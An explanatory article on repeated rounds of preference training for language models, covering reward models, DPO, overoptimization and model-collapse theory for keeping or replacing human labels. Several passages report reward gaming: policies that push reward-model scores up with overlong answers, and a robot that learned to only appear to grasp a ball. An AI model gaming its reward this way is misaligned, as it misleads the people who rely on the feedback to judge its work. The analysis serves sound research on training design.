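# Keeping human labels in repeated rounds of preference training

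## How preference training in rounds works, and two ways to keep people in it

Preference training is a stage in building a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that has only learned to continue internet text does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it first on example answers and then on comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each pick is a preference label. When people do the picking, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

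Developers often repeat preference training in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new answers, a judge compares them, and the next model learns from the comparisons. The judge can be a person or a language model. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets for one widely used family of training methods now consist of labels from a strong language model. In the chapter on preference data, Lambert adds that the exact balance between human and model labels in the newest commercial systems is unknown.

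When models both write the answers and grade them, a grading error in one round can shape the model that does the grading in the next. Developers can keep people in this loop by buying new human judgments every round, or by keeping existing ones in the training data alongside the models' labels. The two methods guard against different faults, and understanding the difference requires knowing what happens inside a round.

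### One round, from prompt to new model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this prompt as typical of what OpenAI's customers asked for: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The language model in training, called the policy, writes two answers to it, which differ because the policy draws each word at random from its own probabilities. Suppose answer A gives five one-line suggestions, while answer B opens with praise for the question and then spends a paragraph on each of eight ideas. A human labeler picks A because the user asked for five.

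That label covers one pair, and the policy will go on to write a great many answers that no judge has compared. So developers train a reward model, usually a language model with a small added output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, connects scores to labels:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

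If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge picks A. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's choice. If the judge picked A, this loss is 0.31. If the judge picked B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction much harder. Only the difference between the scores matters. Under the formula, a judge may label the same pair differently on different occasions, and the choice between two answers of nearly equal quality is close to a coin flip.

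Next comes the policy. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers hold the policy back with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In the version that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

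for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old one, which is zero when both give every answer the same probability. To see the size of the penalty, suppose the policy has become ten times as likely to write answer A as it was at the start. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.23 points of reward.

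Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (normally the starting policy) and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. So the policy already contains an implied score for each answer, namely how much likelier the answer has become than it was under the reference model. Put two of these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that trains the policy on the labeled pair directly:

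$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. DPO widens the gap between A and B. It does not necessarily make A more likely; Lambert describes how the probability of both answers often falls, with B's falling further.

### Why one round is not enough

The reward model learned its scores from answers that the starting policy wrote. Optimization changes the policy, which then writes answers unlike any in the training pairs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) illustrate the problem with length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training pairs, the reward model rewards length, which works well enough within the range of those pairs. The optimizer pushes past that range, to lengths at which another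 paragraph no longer helps the reader, and the score still goes up. The researchers had also seen this in practice, with policies that wrote very long answers where a short one was wanted. Overoptimization is the term for when the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls.

DPO has the same problem, although it trains no reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits results from DPO-type methods with the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. It uses judgments from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in place of human judgments.

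Buying many labels at the start helps only slowly, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their simplified model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve, and a judge has made $M$ comparisons. Those comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and carry no information about the rest. The gain in true quality therefore cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the smaller of two numbers: the KL divergence that the developer allows, and roughly the logarithm of $M$. Once the allowed divergence exceeds that logarithm, allowing more does not raise the limit on the gain. Collecting ten times as many labels raises the logarithm by only 2.3.

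The proof assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about which answers are good. Working in rounds drops that assumption, because the pairs in a later round come from a policy that earlier labels have improved, and this is the reason to repeat the cycle. As Ouyang and colleagues describe it, the developer collects more comparisons on the current best policy, trains a new reward model on them, and then trains a new policy. The new reward model's training data therefore includes answers of the kind it must score.

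Gao and colleagues offer a rough calculation of what this could be worth. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one. In their experiments, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge, true quality followed $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above). Now split the same distance into $k$ rounds with new labels before each. If the constants stay the same and distances add up, every round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the $k$ contributions sum to

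$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The extra term $\beta d\log k$ is the benefit of repeating. It is a projection that rests on two untested assumptions, and it must break down at some number of rounds because $\log k$ grows without limit. The more useful result is that the $\alpha$ term does not change with $k$. Gao and colleagues tie $\beta$ mostly to failures on unfamiliar answers and $\alpha$ to plain noise in the reward model. On this account, new labels on new answers fix those failures but do not reduce the noise.

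### Labels from models, and how a mistake travels

Every repetition needs new labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one preference label costs around a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a strong language model. At those prices, 50,000 comparisons cost $50,000 or more from people and under $500 from a model. Human labels also take time to collect. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labeling company, which might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to throw away more of the early batches because of poor quality. In some fields, such as coding, the buyer has to reserve labelers weeks ahead.

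So a developer may start with human labels and let a model do the labeling afterwards. Suppose the labeling model slightly favors longer answers and picks B for the career prompt. Thousands of labels with the same bias train the reward model to favor length, and the policy trained in that round writes longer answers. If the developer then uses the new policy, or a reward model trained on those labels, as the labeler for the next round, it will probably pick long answers at least as often as the previous labeler did, because it was shaped by the biased labels. Both candidates are also long by now, so the new pairs contain hardly any evidence that a short answer could have been better.

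A fixed outside judge breaks part of this chain. If the same commercial model labels every round and the developer never retrains it, its bias toward longer responses does not grow. But every round still trains the policy on labels with that bias, so the policy's responses can keep getting longer.

In DPO, the mistake can also carry over through the reference model, which changes each round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that errors from wrong labels can then accumulate from round to round. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting, but it then measures the policy's distance from a reference model that has already drifted.

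None of this proves that errors grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) calls repeated preference training a plausible way for a trait such as flattery to become stronger with every generation, but its overall finding is that repeating finetuning mostly produces no further change.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

How much labeling mistakes matter depends on what kind they are. Suppose a tired labeler picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, at random and regardless of what the answers look like. The majority among 25 independent labels of this kind is wrong only about 0.04% of the time. The developer doesn't need to buy 25 labels for the same pair, because a reward model has a similar averaging effect when it fits its scores to thousands of comparisons between similar answers.

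Random error still does some harm while labels are scarce. Gao and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise. Optimization then selects for both, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real and half is noise. In this case, at least, true quality keeps rising with the score.

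Systematic error, by contrast, does not average out with more labels. Suppose answer A is better than B by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that an accurate judge would pick A 73% of the time. If B is longer and the judge unknowingly adds two points to the longer answer, B wins 73% of the labels instead. The reward model then learns that B is better by one point, and more labels from the same judge only make that wrong estimate more precise.

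Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic data (labels from models) is low-noise and high-bias. If that is right, adding more cheap model labels does not correct their errors, because the errors point in the same direction. Human data is only relatively low-bias, though. People can be swayed by an answer's opening words, its length, or its agreement with their own opinions, and a reward model learns those habits as readily as it learns good judgment. Labelers may also choose what merely looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Human labels tie training to what people picked, which is not the same as what would have served them best, and more human data in later rounds cannot fix that.

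### Retained and fresh human labels

Retained human labels are judgments from earlier rounds that stay in the training set to protect against forgetting. Suppose the starting policy sometimes wrote rude answers and people marked them down. After a few rounds the policy no longer writes any, so the newest pairs contain none. If a reward model is trained on those pairs alone, little prevents it from scoring a rude answer highly should the policy start writing them again. The old labels keep examples of rude answers, marked down, in the data. They also contain no inherited error, since no model in the chain helped make them, and a developer can reuse them for only the cost of computation.

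The weakness of retained labels is that they compare the old policy's answers. People who chose between one-line suggestions and paragraphs in round one did not judge whether a twelve-page answer is worse than a ten-page one. A reward model that generalizes well may still predict which is worse from the retained labels, but this kind of extrapolation leads to overoptimization.

Fresh human labels are new judgments, collected in the current round on the current policy's answers, so they cover the twelve-page answers. They also let a developer compare human and model judgments on the same sort of answer, which can reveal systematic errors in the model's labels. Mixing the two kinds of label does not necessarily remove those errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses training on the pooled human and AI labels, with no distinction between them, as its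 naive baseline, and proposes a method that accounts for the bias explicitly. In its summarization and dialogue experiments, the "human" labels came from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The drawback of fresh labels is that the developer has to pay for them and wait weeks for them in every round.

How much either kind of label affects training depends on what the developer does with old data. Under replacement, each round trains only on its new labels, while under accumulation it trains on all labels gathered so far, including the original human ones. Wolf and colleagues call these options "take last" and "concatenate", and add a compromise that samples from all rounds to keep the training set the same size. The human share, written $p$, is the fraction of a round's new labels that come from people.

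These settings are easy to confuse, because $p$ describes the new labels and not the whole training set. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labels in round one, all from people, and 10,000 more in each of rounds two to five. The training set in round five then looks like this:

| Old data | Human share $p$ from round two on | Labels in the set | Retained human labels | Fresh human labels | Human part of the set |
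|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Replacement | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Accumulation | 0 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 20% |
| Accumulation | 0.1 | 50,000 | 13,000 | 1,000 | 28% |

With accumulation and no new human labels, the original 10,000 stay in the training set, which grows by 10,000 labels a round. Their share falls to a fifth in round five and a tenth in round ten. Any proof that accumulation limits the growth of error has to hold even as that share shrinks.

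## Theory: why keeping old data limits the growth of random error

In the simplest mathematical model of repeated training, keeping old data provably holds the error from random labeling mistakes below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds follow. If new data replaces the old data each round, this error grows without limit.

The model is linear regression, and it contains no language model, no pairs of answers and no people. Every item is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, which can stand for measurable features of an answer, such as its length. The item's true value is a weighted sum of those numbers, $x\cdot w^*$, and a label is the true value plus random noise:

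$$y = x\cdot w^* + \epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

In round one, the true weights $w^*$ produce $T$ labels, which stand in for the human labels. In each later round, the latest fitted model produces $T$ labels from its estimated weights, with new noise of the same size. The question is how far the estimated weights end up from $w^*$.

### Replacement

Let $X$ be the table of $T$ items, one per row, and $E_1$ the noise in the first round's labels. Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, multiplies the labels by the matrix $A=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$. Since $AX$ is the identity matrix, the fitted weights are

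$$\hat w_1 = A(Xw^* + E_1) = w^* + AE_1$$

The test error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true value on new items. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, this equals the squared distance between $\hat w_1$ and $w^*$, and its expected value is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

More labels lower the error, and more features to learn about raise it. With $\sigma^2=1$, $d=50$ and $T=500$, it comes to $50/449$, or 0.111.

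Under replacement, the round-two model sees only labels that the round-one model made, $X\hat w_1 + E_2$. Its weights are therefore $\hat w_2 = \hat w_1 + AE_2 = w^* + A(E_1+E_2)$. Nothing in the new data separates $E_1$ from the truth, so the second model learns both. After $n$ rounds the weights are $w^* + A(E_1+\dots+E_n)$. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add, and the test error is

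$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

In the example, the error after ten rounds is 1.11. If the true values have variance 1, a model that predicts zero for every item has an error of 1, so the chain of models is already worse than that by round nine.

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, proved this linear growth for large samples, with new items in every round. They count only the synthetic generations, so their ninth generation is round ten here. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, restated the result in the form above and then asked what happens when the old data is kept.

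### Accumulation

Their version reuses the same items $X$ in every round, which makes the algebra short. When several batches of labels cover the same items, the least-squares fit to all of them is the average of the fits to each. In round two there are two batches. The original labels alone would give $\hat w_1$, and the new labels alone would give $\hat w_1 + AE_2$. The average is

$$\hat w_2 = \hat w_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}AE_2$$

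In round three, the two old batches still average to $\hat w_2$, and the new one gives $\hat w_2 + AE_3$. Weighting them two to one gives $\hat w_3 = \hat w_2 + \frac{1}{3}AE_3$. The pattern continues, so after $n$ rounds

$$\hat w_n = w^* + A\left(E_1 + \frac{E_2}{2} + \frac{E_3}{3} + \dots + \frac{E_n}{n}\right)$$

Round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training set when it arrives, so its noise enters with weight $1/i$. The test error is a squared quantity, so that noise counts $1/i^2$:

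$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The sum $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.645. In the example, the error after ten rounds is 0.173, and it can never pass 0.183.

This also explains why the shrinking share of original labels does no harm here. The synthetic labels come from models that had already learned approximately the right weights from the original ones. Each synthetic label reflects the earlier model's weights plus a little noise, which the data already in the set dilutes.

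In the formula, the weight on $E_1$ is 1 in every round. Synthetic labels do not dilute the random mistakes in the original human labels, because every later model inherits those mistakes and passes them on in its own labels. Accumulation therefore never reduces the error below that of the first model. In this setting a developer would do best to stop after round one, since model labels add noise and no new information about $w^*$. Later rounds are worthwhile in preference training because they cover new answers, which the regression leaves out.

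### More data is not the explanation

The larger size of an accumulated training set is not enough to limit the error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examine a control for size, which they credit to correspondence with the researchers behind the replacement result. In round $i$, the developer discards all old data and draws $i\times T$ new labels from the latest model, matching the size of the accumulated set. Averaging over $i$ times as many labels divides the variance of the new noise by $i$, so round $i$ contributes $1/i$ to the error, compared with $1/i^2$ when the developer keeps old data. Over $n$ rounds, the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$ grows like $\log n$ and has no limit.

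Dohmatob and colleagues had described the same case as a way to offset deterioration with extra data and training effort, not to avoid it. They also remarked that using the data from intermediate rounds could in principle avoid it. The control needs far more labeling than accumulation, which draws only $T$ new labels a round, and still has a larger final error.

The control discards both the original labels and all the older synthetic labels. The algebra above can separate the effects of discarding each. If the developer drops the original human labels after round one but keeps every synthetic batch, round two trains on one batch, round three trains on two, and the noise of round $i$ enters with weight $1/(i-1)$. The error again has a limit, but a higher one of $1+\pi^2/6$, or about 2.645, times the first round's error. The table gives the test error for all four policies in the worked example.

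| Round | Replacement | Growing synthetic set | Accumulation without the original labels | Accumulation with the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.167 | 0.223 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.557 | 0.254 | 0.270 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.326 | 0.283 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 11.1 | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.182 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.295 | 0.183 |

In this model, keeping old data of any kind puts a limit on random error, and keeping the original labels lowers that limit by more than a third. The original labels matter most early. Dropping them adds a full extra unit of noise in round two, and the error stays higher in every later round.

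### Beyond linear regression

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, show that the result for straight-line fits also holds for the exponential family, a broad class of statistical models that includes most of the textbook distributions. As the number of labels per round becomes large, the variance of the fitted parameters grows by a factor of $n$ under replacement and by a factor of $\sum 1/i^2$ under accumulation. The same factors apply to the expected gap between the true and fitted probabilities, measured by KL divergence.

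The inverse of $\pi^2/6$ is about 0.608, so under their bound, a developer who starts with 10,000 human labels and accumulates data forever still has a model as accurate as one fitted once to about 6,080 human labels.

The class includes logistic regression, which is the closest the theory comes to preference labels. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r=\theta\cdot x$, then the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B is $\sigma(\theta\cdot(x_A-x_B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss, not the noise level. This is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The features would be fixed if a developer froze the language model inside the reward model and trained only the output layer. Developers normally train the rest of the network too, so the features change from round to round.

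Dey and Donoho also ran logistic regression for 50 rounds on four public datasets, including medical records and the Titanic passenger list, with recorded outcomes in place of human labels. Test loss barely rose under accumulation and rose far more under replacement. Accumulation also slowed the rise in a test on image features, where they stopped the fitting early to save computation.

There is no comparable formula for the compromise that Wolf and colleagues use, a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Dey and Donoho simulated this method over 100 rounds for a simple estimation problem. The error seemed to level off above the $\pi^2/6$ line, but they could not tell whether it had stopped growing or was growing very slowly.

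### Whether this counts as avoiding collapse

Researchers disagree about what these results show, largely because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject and use the regression above as their case study. If collapse means that error grows without limit, as in the theory of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation avoids it and replacement does not. If collapse means any increase in error over training on real data alone, accumulation collapses too, since its error is 0.183 compared with 0.111 for real data. If collapse means that the model's outputs lose their variety, neither policy collapses in this setting.

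The same ambiguity caused a dispute over one graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a sequence of image generators on accumulating data, and the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They reported that keeping the real data only delays degradation, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that both readings are correct under the definitions each group used.

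For a developer who plans five rounds, the size of the error at round five matters more than whether the error has a limit. In the example, that error is 0.163 under accumulation and 0.557 under replacement, and this difference would be useful even if the error under accumulation kept growing slowly without limit. The error with the growing synthetic set does grow without limit, but after 100 rounds it is about half of what replacement reaches in ten.

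Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that it is unrealistic to assume that new data replaces old data, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. That objection applies to pretraining on web text. In preference training, a developer controls the dataset and can easily train on the newest batch alone, so the unfavorable formula can apply. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still lists accumulating data instead of replacing it among the remedies.

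### Where preference training departs from the theorem

The $\pi^2/6$ bound assumes that the noise averages to zero and is independent from round to round. A labeling model that consistently favors long answers violates this assumption. Suppose each batch of model labels raises the weight on length by 0.1 relative to the model that produced it. Under accumulation, round $i$ adds only $0.1/i$, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because $\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ has no limit. After ten rounds the weight is 0.19 too high, compared with 0.9 under replacement. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove a related negative result for a single mixture of real and systematically different synthetic data.

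Even a labeler with no such taste can break the condition by being too consistent. The logistic version of the theorem assumes that the model draws its labels at random from its own probabilities, so if it gives answer A a 73% chance of winning, it picks B 27% of the time. A labeling model that always picks the answer it scores higher picks A every time. Suppose people preferred A in 73% of the original comparisons, a gap of one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Adding an equal number of model labels that all favor A raises A's share to about 87% and the fitted gap to 1.9 points. If each round adds another such batch, the gap reaches 3.6 points by round ten and keeps growing. The ranking is still right, but the reward model greatly overstates how strongly people prefer A, and policy training weighs this inflated reward against the KL penalty. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled their synthetic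 data with some randomness throughout, and left deterministic generation and the kind of human filtering used in RLHF to future work.

The linear formulas also require more labels per round than features, while a neural reward model usually has far more parameters than labels. With too few labels, models can degrade even when the labels contain no noise. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe analyze this case under replacement. With half as many labels as features, the first fit recovers half of the true weights' squared length, because the labels don't constrain the remaining directions and least squares sets those to zero. If each round uses new items, each later fit halves what is left, and about 3% remains after five fits. If every round uses the same items, the loss stays at one half.

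Accumulating data prevents further loss here because the first model exactly fits both the original labels and the labels it generated. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest norm that fit all the data, and these are the first model's weights again. This is a simple version of how keeping human labels protects against forgetting in preference training.

The items do not stay the same in preference training, because each new policy writes different answers. On its own, this does surprisingly little to the growth of error. Take a model with one feature, and let $s_i$ be the sum of its squared values among the items of round $i$. The noise of round $i$ then adds $\sigma^2 s_i/(s_1+\dots+s_i)^2$ to the squared error in the weight. For every round after the first, that is less than

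$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{s_1+\dots+s_{i-1}}-\frac{1}{s_1+\dots+s_i}\right)$$

and these differences add up to less than $\sigma^2/s_1$, which is the error of round one. So whatever items the later rounds contain, the squared error in the weight at most doubles, compared with a factor of 1.645 when the items never change.

The first model's error can be much larger on unfamiliar answers. In the worked example, each of the 50 features contributes about 0.0022 to the first model's test error of 0.111. If the policy moves to answers whose length is typically ten times as far from the original average, the contribution from length rises a hundredfold and the total error triples to 0.33, before any model labels are added to the data. The theorem limits how much worse later models get than the first, which may itself be poor on such answers.

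The calculation also assumes that the true relationship remains a straight line at those lengths, which is false if people stop liking answers past a certain length. Guo (2026) claims in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that the number of labels needed for preference learning jumps abruptly whenever the assumed preference model is wrong. For generative models, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a mismatch between synthetic data and the target distribution as a main source of error that speeds up collapse.

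Optimization is the most serious departure from the theory's assumptions. The bound concerns average error on randomly drawn items, while policy training favors the answers that score highest, including those that score high by mistake. Suppose that after ten rounds of accumulation a policy picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good answers. The scoring errors have a variance of 0.173, so a standard deviation of 0.42, and the largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations. The winning answer's score is therefore about 1.35 points too high on average. It would be 3.4 points too high under replacement and 1.1 with the round-one model. Accumulation keeps most of its advantage over replacement, but a small average error no longer means a small error on the answers the policy writes.

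If the model that made these errors also labels the next round's pairs, it repeats them. The retained human labels cannot reveal the part that comes from $E_1$, because $E_1$ is the noise in those labels. When a person compares two of the new answers, the judgment does not depend on $E_1$.

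## Theory: how large the human share must be

Accumulating labels across rounds limits the harm from random labeling mistakes, even if people label nothing after round one. It only slows the growth of systematic errors, such as a labeling model's bias toward long answers, so these errors are the main reason to buy human labels in later rounds. The number of human labels a developer needs depends on how fast these errors grow.

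### A calculation for systematic error

The following calculation does not come from the literature, and it models little beyond the build-up of error over rounds. Let $\theta_n$ be a model's average systematic error after round $n$, such as how many points it overrates a long answer by. People label everything in round one, and their labels are assumed to be right on average, so $\theta_1=0$. From round two on, people supply a share $p$ of the new labels. The latest model supplies the rest, and its labels have its own error plus a further error $\delta$. Each new model learns the average error of its training set.

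Under replacement, that set is the newest batch alone:

$$\theta_n=(1-p)(\theta_{n-1}+\delta)$$

Under accumulation, the $n-1$ older batches have an average error of $\theta_{n-1}$, and the new batch makes up $1/n$ of the set:

$$\theta_n=\frac{n-p}{n}\,\theta_{n-1}+\frac{(1-p)\,\delta}{n}$$

| Old data | Human share $p$ | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 | 4δ | 9δ | 99δ | none |
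| Replacement | 0.1 | 3.1δ | 5.5δ | 9.0δ | 9δ |
| Replacement | 0.5 | 0.94δ | 1.0δ | 1.0δ | δ |
| Accumulation | 0 | 1.28δ | 1.93δ | 4.19δ | none |
| Accumulation | 0.1 | 1.10δ | 1.60δ | 3.10δ | 9δ |
| Accumulation | 0.5 | 0.51δ | 0.65δ | 0.89δ | δ |

Over ten rounds, keeping old data alone cuts the error to 1.93δ, compared with 5.5δ for a 10% human share alone. Combining the two lowers the error modestly further, to 1.60δ.

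The rows with $p=0$ show the drift from the previous section, which under accumulation equals $\delta(H_n-1)$, with $H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$, and never stops. For any $p$ above zero, the error under both policies tends to the same limit:

$$\theta_\infty=\delta\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Replacement approaches the limit much faster than accumulation. At $p=0.1$, replacement gets halfway there in about seven further rounds, while accumulation takes about 1,500.

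The limit gives a rule for choosing $p$. If the developer can tolerate an error of $\tau$, then

$$p\ge\frac{\delta}{\delta+\tau}$$

Suppose each batch of model labels adds δ = 0.1 to the reward model's weight on length, and the developer can tolerate a weight that is 0.3 too high. People must then supply a quarter of the new labels. If the developer can tolerate only 0.1, people must supply half. This rule is much too strict over only a few rounds, because the error is still far below its long-run limit. Keeping the error under 1.5δ forever takes a 40% human share, but keeping it under 1.5δ through round ten takes only about 14%.

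The rule also depends on how much of its error a labeling model passes on. If it passes on a multiple $a$ of the error, the limit becomes

$$\theta_\infty=\frac{(1-p)\,\delta}{1-a(1-p)}$$

as long as $a(1-p)$ is below 1. An outside judge that the developer never retrains has $a=0$, and a 10% human share then leaves an error of 0.9δ instead of 9δ. With $a=0.5$ the error is 1.6δ, and it stays finite even without human labels. If $a$ is above 1, each round amplifies the error, and no limit exists unless $p$ exceeds $1-1/a$. For $a=1.2$ that is about 17%. Below this share the error grows without limit even under accumulation, only more slowly.

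Whether the error stays finite is in doubt only if $a\ge1$, but how large it ends up matters in every case. Much of the disagreement among published thresholds comes from confusing these two questions.

### Whether the loop amplifies errors

In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) study repeated training with a fixed set of real data, for models that generate data such as images. In each round, the latest model trains further on the original real data plus $\lambda$ newly generated items for every real one, and older generated items are dropped. In preference training, this corresponds to a developer who keeps the round-one human labels, replaces the model labels each round and buys no new human labels.

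They call the process stable if a model that starts close to the best one its architecture allows moves back to it. They prove stability when

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the output of the best possible model, $\alpha$ measures how sharply the training objective peaks at that model, and $L$ measures how much the shape of the peak changes when the data shift. If the best model reproduces the real data exactly, the condition is $\lambda<\frac12$, so more than two thirds of the training set must be real. The required share of real data rises as the best model's output gets further from the real data.

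The condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether anything like it is necessary. It is not necessary in the simplest case, a model that estimates only an average. Each round multiplies that model's distance from the truth by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the distance shrinks for any finite $\lambda$. Their image experiments also show no general threshold at $\lambda = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one type of image generator remained stable up to equal amounts of real and generated data ($\lambda = 1$). On a set of face photographs, the same type was stable only for $\lambda$ below 0.5.

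The theorem assumes that no round adds new systematic error, which is why the model can return all the way to the best one. Bertrand and colleagues conclude from it that stability may not require fresh real data, provided that the first model is good enough and the fixed real data make up a large enough share of each training set. If every round added a systematic error $\delta$, reusing a real dataset would only keep the error finite.

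A later result gives the amplification factor more directly. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study several models that train on one another's output. For a single model their factor is

$$\beta=\frac{\lambda M}{\alpha+\lambda(\alpha-L\varepsilon)}$$

where $M$ measures how strongly a change in the generating model's parameters alters the training signal for the next. A value below 1 guarantees stability near an equilibrium, if one exists. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\beta$ equals $a(1-p)$ from the calculation above, with $a=M/\alpha$ and $1-p$ the synthetic share.

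With $\alpha=1$, $L\varepsilon=0.2$ and $M=1.2$, the condition from Bertrand and colleagues guarantees stability when at least 71% of the data is real, and the condition from Wei and colleagues guarantees it when at least 29% is. Both theorems can hold for the same model, because each gives a share that is sufficient for stability and neither shows that smaller shares fail.

A similar result holds for networks of models. Suppose four such models all take their synthetic data from one of them. A simple bound based on the overall strength of the connections requires 62% real data. Analyzing the feedback loops brings the requirement back to 29%, because the only loop is that one model training on its own synthetic data. Wei and colleagues call the simple bound conservative.

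### How much data there is

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They use linear regression with a single mixture of real and synthetic labels. The synthetic labels come from a different rule, and $c^2$ is the average squared gap between that rule and the true one. With $d$ features and a large number of labels $N$, the test error is approximately

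$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+(1-p)^2c^2$$

The second term is the square of the one-round result above, with $c$ in place of $\delta$. Adding labels shrinks the noise term but not the second, so the error levels off at $(1-p)^2c^2$. Dohmatob and colleagues call this plateau "collapse", which occurs unless the synthetic share falls toward zero.

With 1% synthetic labels, the plateau is only $0.0001\,c^2$. If $c^2=1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and there are 50 features, random noise causes a larger error than this until the dataset reaches 500,000 labels. A developer with 50,000 labels would have a noise error of 0.001, ten times the plateau. With 10% synthetic labels, the plateau is 0.01, and the noise error falls to that level at 5,000 labels. "As little as 1%" therefore describes what happens as datasets grow without end, and a preference dataset may be too small for it to matter.

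Their language-model experiment fits this reading. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of simple children's stories and synthetic versions that another GPT-2 model had written. When a moderate share of the stories was synthetic, the models improved more slowly with extra data. They did not observe the plateau, but they expect it to appear eventually.

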